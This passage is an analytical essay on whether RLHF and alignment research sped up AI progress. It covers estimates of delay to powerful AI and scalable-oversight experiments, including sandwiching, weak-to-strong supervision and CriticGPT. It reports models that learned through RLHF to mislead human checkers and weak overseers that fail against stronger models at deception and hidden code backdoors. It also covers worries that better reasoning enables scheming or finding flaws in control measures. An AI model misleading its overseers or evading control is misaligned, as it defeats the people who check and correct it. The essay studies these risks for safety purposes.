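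Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, seemed to test this in February 2023, when it became notorious for its hostility to users. Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF and got a product it could not sell, and he predicted that it would need RLHF to fix it. However, his account of the training came from a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Another participant replied that Microsoft must have done its supervised training badly, because Bing repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. Bing could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Bing's failure is poor evidence about RLHF because its training is unknown and so much else about it was different.

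In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus said of ChatGPT, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". He said that the team had used a method similar to InstructGPT's and that adding conversational data had a big positive effect. Some of the success that Habryka credited to RLHF may therefore have come from that data, which a company could also have used for supervised fine-tuning. But on a podcast by the software company Arize, Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's lead author, called the reward model the "really critical piece" of the method.

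Christiano was right that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Schulman in a 2024 interview as the person who had led its creation. Schulman was also the lead author of the 2017 paper on PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. He clearly had the skills to build something like RLHF without Christiano. It is harder to know whether he would have chosen to train language models on human preferences, and when.

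A company without RLHF could probably have released a popular chatbot by 2023, but it would have been less reliable and would have needed more handwritten examples. This is closer to Christiano's view than to Habryka's. Not having RLHF could still have delayed the release by some months while the company found the right examples and became confident enough to release the chatbot.

### How much time was lost

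UBS, a bank, estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. The bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. ChatGPT grew more than Habryka had expected, and he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

He and Christiano had already tried to estimate that impact in weeks. Each considered a different hypothetical change to history, though people often contrast their figures.

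| Who made the estimate | What they imagine not happening | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | ChatGPT, with the investment and competition it caused | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Habryka, if half of that is due to RLHF | RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |

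Habryka began by guessing that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano at first found the $10 billion totally unreasonable, because many other things had also affected investment, including GPT-3, better chips and decisions at Google. He thought that if each got credit on that scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

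He later noticed that this objection was partly a mistake. Independent influences sometimes push in opposite directions, so it is their squares that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred separate influences of $10 billion each:

100 × 10² = 100²

Habryka and Christiano also had different totals in mind. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made ChatGPT's $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total, and Christiano was then probably happy to agree. Another participant thought the large companies could not usefully spend nearly that much and guessed about $50 billion between them, which would make ChatGPT's share larger.

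So most of the disagreement was about how money turns into time. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show a calculation, but a figure he gave elsewhere leads to a similar answer. He thought that 10 percent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power is limited. If money works the same way, then for each year of extra investment

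time gained = 52 weeks × (2 to 5 percent) × 0.3 = 0.3 to 0.8 weeks

Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level AI. Multiplying by three to five gives about one to four weeks for each year the extra spending lasts. Even at four weeks a year, the extra spending would have to last two to four years to reach 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka did not do this calculation, but he added an allowance for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which is a reason to expect the effect to last.

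Christiano expected the speedup to fade because he thought the capability overhang would probably have closed by the release of GPT-4 even without ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly brought money into AI a few months earlier, and its effect should be measured by how much money came early and how many months early it came.

This is a good reason to think that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI only a little, but a much weaker reason to think the same of RLHF. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, which might have impressed people less without it. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks covers only the decision to release ChatGPT, so it neither includes nor limits the effect of RLHF on everything that came afterwards.

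He guessed that his own work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Over four years that comes to between three and six days, which matches the few days he claimed. The estimate covers his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, but it leaves out what others on the team contributed, so the total for RLHF must be larger.

Christiano also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers did any kind of safety research, without worrying about advancing capabilities, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1 percent. One percent of a decade is still about five weeks. Like his other estimate for the whole field, this one is not much of a guide to a case as unusual as RLHF.

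He also blamed the release instead of the research because Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT and kept it for research, without creating any public excitement. This shows that a lab can have RLHF without starting a race. But it also shows that researchers have little control over a method once several companies can use it, since one company's product release was enough to start the race.

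Cotra's hundred-to-one test does not settle the matter either. Suppose the research behind RLHF cost $20 million, an invented figure, and was responsible for half of Habryka's $10 billion. Each dollar of research then attracted $250 of AI investment, which fails the test. If the research was responsible for only a tenth, each dollar attracted $50, which passes. But the limit of a hundred was based on AI spending in 2021. With Habryka's total for 2023, and alignment work still at $200 million a year, the limit would be between 1,000 and 2,500, and RLHF would pass even if it was responsible for half. Part of that increase in the limit arises only because Habryka counted more kinds of spending than Cotra did.

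All these figures depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had had the same base models but no RLHF, which nobody can observe. Investment rose after ChatGPT, but it was already rising, and there was no comparison group for estimating ChatGPT's share. Habryka's estimate of 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF alone seems high if imitation would have worked nearly as well. The estimate of a few days for the whole programme seems low because it leaves out most of the people involved and all of the competition that followed. An effect of a few weeks is more plausible than either, but the evidence can't rule out several months.

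### Reasoning models

The 2023 estimates left out RLHF's possible contribution to reasoning models, which may matter more. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train these models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the result instead of a person. If experience with RLHF helped developers build reasoning models sooner, it contributed to gains in ability as well as to better behavior.

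Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more consistent. If a model that solves a problem once in 32 tries learns to solve it every time, its score on a single try rises, but its score with 32 tries does not. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, both scores rose. The model's scores on six tests outside mathematics barely changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points. Models that did better before the training also tended to do better after it, so the original training still mattered a great deal.

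RLHF, by contrast, barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. Rewarding a model for pleasing human judges evidently has different effects from rewarding it for correct answers, even when the learning algorithm is similar. That counts against treating RLHF and reasoning training as one invention. Training on checkable answers also doesn't require contractors or a model of their preferences, and PPO existed before anyone used it on a large language model.

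Safety researchers may have passed on engineering experience. Christiano recalled that the first RLHF project on language models, which Geoffrey Irving led at OpenAI, required a lot of new infrastructure. Irving later moved to DeepMind, where he co-wrote a paper on a system that scored 87.3 percent on school mathematics problems with the help of reinforcement learning and a reward model that judged final answers. OpenAI listed that score among the best earlier results for comparison with GPT-4.

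That link runs through one person, and DeepMind had many other reinforcement learning experts who could have had the same idea. It doesn't show how long reasoning models would have taken without RLHF. But if the earlier work led to them even six months sooner, its effect was larger than any of the estimates from 2023.

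## Whether the safety work can be told apart from product work

If training models to please their users also speeds up AI, the case for Cotra's programme depends on the work that companies would not do for profit. That work is mainly sandwiching, where the trainers know less than the model. When Cotra published the proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that its most celebrated results would come from such work.

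### Wentworth's challenge

Wentworth liked the proposal's focus on experiments, but he thought the central problem in alignment was that people cannot reliably judge results. A project that measures success by human approval will reward work that looks good, whether or not it is. His example was a person who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator but doesn't know enough to ask the right questions about the design, let alone evaluate it.

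Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. She replied that attempts at sandwiching might produce the new ideas needed to solve it, and that a success would impress machine learning researchers more than another demonstration of plain human feedback. Wentworth answered that making something impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve, the most impressive results will come from projects that avoided it. Cotra thought they disagreed about whether the problem was that hard. She said few people had tried to solve it, and nobody knew whether it was pretty easy, very hard or somewhere in between.

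Wentworth thought people had been trying for centuries to combine one person's goals with another's expertise. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would. Rohin Shah suggested that AI might allow remedies that aren't practical for any business, such as an owner who studies the relevant law for a year, or a vast team of copies of the owner. Cotra's example was choosing a house by sending copies of herself to inspect every neighbourhood and report back. Wentworth saw no reason to expect many copies, each working on a small piece, to match one person with plenty of time. House-hunting is easy to split up, but the danger in a contract may lie in how two clauses interact, and a copy who reads only one of them will miss it.

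### The experiments

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages that the participants had too little time to read. They could discuss each question with a language model that was often wrong. The researchers used the correct answers in place of experts, and only for scoring.

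People with the model's help did clearly better than people without it, and better than the model alone. They must therefore have drawn on the model's knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes. But the researchers did not train a model on these judgements, so they tested only half of what Cotra had described. The help was also ordinary conversation with a chatbot, which Bowman and colleagues considered a trivial baseline, so a company selling chatbots could have advertised the same result.

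OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, replaced the less capable humans with a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a weak model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to train a strong one. They also trained the strong model directly on correct answers to see how good it could be. Their measure was

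performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 on language tasks. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the performance gap between the two models when its training encouraged it to stay confident in answers that contradicted the supervisor's. This method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap on that task. They concluded that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without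 further work.

Using a small model in place of people avoids the cost of hiring them, but a small model's mistakes are not much like a person's. A powerful model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for it to predict, and therefore to copy.

The best evidence for Wentworth's worry comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people checked a model's answers under a time limit. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the task. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on QuALITY and by 18 points on programming problems. Without being asked to deceive anyone, the model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and to defend false answers with more plausible arguments.

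A developer who looked only at approval would have recorded this as progress. The researchers could tell it wasn't because they had the correct answers, and sandwiching builds that check into the experiment. Plain RLHF has no such check, so Wentworth's objection applies much more strongly to the "no holds barred" versions of Cotra's proposal than to sandwiching.

### When companies need oversight too

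By 2024 the people judging ChatGPT's code were missing many of its errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to help them with a model that writes critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find such bugs.

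Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The model caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated flawless.

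OpenAI announced that it was starting to bring similar models into its RLHF process. This was both quality control for a product and roughly the kind of scalable oversight Cotra wanted. In 2021, excluding the best judges made a task harder than any business needed it to be. Once models surpass the judges a company can hire, the company has the same problem without having to set it up. So this difference between Cotra's work and profit-seeking was real, but it was bound to shrink as models improved.

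The distinction between safety work and product work hasn't disappeared, because a company may want the next useful tool without wanting to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

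Leike and Burns moved to Anthropic and contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues. Their method uses no human labels. It searches for a consistent set of answers, each of which the model can predict from the others, then trains the model on that set. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method worked as well as training on the correct answers. The researchers also used it to build a reward model and then an assistant, and both outperformed versions trained with human supervision.

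That result is as useful to a company that pays for human labels as it is to anyone worried about supervising superhuman models. However, the method is seriously limited because it can bring out only concepts the model has already learned. It cannot teach a model what a particular person wants if nothing in the original training made that preference stand out.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, reports less encouraging results for cases where the stronger model is an opponent. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, and calculated how well a chain of overseers could do if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. With a gap that large, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate, but only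 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10 percent at finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9 percent in a war game.

Games are a crude model of supervision, and the success rates depend on the rules. But the methods that have worked best were tested mostly on models that were not trying to defeat them. Cotra guessed that the problem was between pretty easy and very hard, and that range has narrowed less than she might have hoped. Getting a cooperative model to use its knowledge has proved fairly tractable, unlike supervising a model that works against its overseer.

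### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

If the same research can serve both purposes, researchers could try to separate them by measurement, as Dan Hendrycks recommended in 2022. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested how well existing safety benchmarks did this. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score for each model that accounted for as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely the scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability score.

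Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general ability. These included TruthfulQA, the ETHICS test of moral judgement, and MT-Bench, which measures how much people would like a chatbot's answers. They also included QuALITY, one of the tests that Bowman and colleagues had used. A developer could raise all these scores by training a bigger model and describe the result as safety progress.

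Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not simply improve with capability, however. More capable models tended to do worse on measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should concentrate on properties like these because ordinary progress will not improve them.

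Even two measures of the same property can differ. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose one model is right half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence. Its Brier score is 0.25. A second model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent, which gives

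0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

When two models are both perfectly calibrated, the more knowledgeable one can still get a much better Brier score. Accordingly, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability very closely, while a measure that only compared confidence with accuracy hardly did.

A strong correlation of this kind shows that companies will probably improve the property anyway, so a safety researcher who works on it has a small counterfactual effect. The property can still matter for safety. For example, a model that recognizes more falsehoods is less likely to mislead people by accident. Research on a weakly correlated property may also have side effects. A technique for reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot more popular and bring in investment, as Habryka complained RLHF had done.

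Sandwiching does fairly well by this standard if researchers report the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers. This measure compares a model with its own ceiling, so a more capable model does not automatically score higher. A participant's accuracy on QuALITY, by contrast, will rise with any better assistant.

### Improving only the abilities that safety needs

In 2026 the dispute moved to a more ambitious version of the idea. Because AI may soon do much of the research on AI safety, some researchers want to improve the abilities this research requires ahead of those that make AI dangerous. One candidate is conceptual reasoning, the kind used in philosophy, where no experiment or proof can settle a question. A blogger sympathetic to improving AI reasoning wrote in *define measure and improve reasoning qualities* that the same ability helps researchers align AI and helps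 a misaligned AI take control, and wanted a better explanation of why improving it would favour safety.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Redwood Research and Anthropic, describes a measure of conceptual reasoning that combines three tests. The main test, with 60 percent of the weight, compares a model's ratings of 1,461 philosophical and strategic arguments with those of human experts. The other two have 20 percent each. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The other has 407 questions on decision theory, many about how an agent should act when dealing with copies of itself.

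Experts disagree somewhat about arguments, so the team estimated that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the first test. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

A critic on LessWrong argued that better conceptual reasoning would speed up capabilities research as well as safety research. AI systems are bad at both partly for the same reasons, including poor judgement on messy questions and unreliability where there is no correct answer to check against. Techniques also spread, as when chain-of-thought prompting, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, led to reasoning models. The critic doubted that a lack of philosophical skill was the main obstacle to using AI for safety research, because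 people cannot hand that research to an AI they don't trust, however clever it is.

Suppose a project makes AI useful for conceptual safety research six months sooner, but brings dangerous AI forward by one month. Researchers who rely on AI gain five months, but people negotiating a treaty or persuading legislators lose a month, and better AI may do little to help them. The critic was particularly worried about this kind of slow political work, including efforts to pause AI development.

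A supporter of the plan, who had also written *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, replied that companies already work so hard to improve models' general abilities that an outsider can add little. Nielsen used much the same observation, that the market supplies whatever sells, to argue against alignment work, while the supporter used it to defend work on what the market neglects. The supporter compared conceptual reasoning to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could make a model much better at Ainu, including at debating ethics in Ainu, without making it much better at debating ethics in English.

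The supporter had also seen skills fail to transfer. While building a decision theory dataset, the team sometimes saw older Claude models make absurd arithmetic mistakes, such as preferring an action "because 0>1". The models could do the arithmetic elsewhere but apparently failed to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. A few training examples might fix that, which would help with decision theory without teaching the models any new mathematics.

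This argument is more convincing for some projects than for others. Recorded discussions between philosophers are unlikely to help anyone design a better chip, but a general method for training models on questions without checkable answers would be valuable to every AI company. The supporter mostly agreed, and thought outsiders should avoid inventing general methods, chiefly because companies would probably find them anyway. Christiano gave the same defence for RLHF, and it has the same weakness here.

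The pseudonymous williawa (2026) made a different objection in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, arguing that today's models are already somewhat misaligned and that they don't scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals, in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. Fixing that weakness could produce coherent, misaligned agents before people have got much useful work out of the safer models. Supporters of the plan to accelerate conceptual reasoning had themselves called scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expected the gain for safety to be larger.

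An AI that wanted to cooperate secretly with copies of itself would need to reason well about how they will act, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already answered 98 percent of the decision theory questions about this correctly. If weakness in that area was a protection, it is mostly gone, and it went without any special effort to improve conceptual reasoning. Performance at judging open-ended arguments is still well below its ceiling, so williawa's warning applies more strongly there.

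The critic said that it would be persuasive to see examples of a narrow ability being improved by a mechanism that nobody could use to improve other abilities. The supporter offered no comparable test, and said that the decision to work on conceptual reasoning did not depend much on how far the effects of training spread to other abilities. The supporter was more concerned about abilities that would help an AI take over and that companies are not already trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Evidence that training in philosophy improved those abilities would therefore count against the plan more than evidence of a small gain in coding.

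The index provides some evidence for each side. Scores rose steadily as companies released more capable models, which suggests that much of this ability comes with general progress. But the models from Anthropic, Google and Meta that did best on many other benchmarks were not their companies' best on this one, so this ability can vary separately from general capability to some degree. A more direct test would be to train a model on philosophical arguments and compare its gains on the index with its gains at AI research and at evading control.
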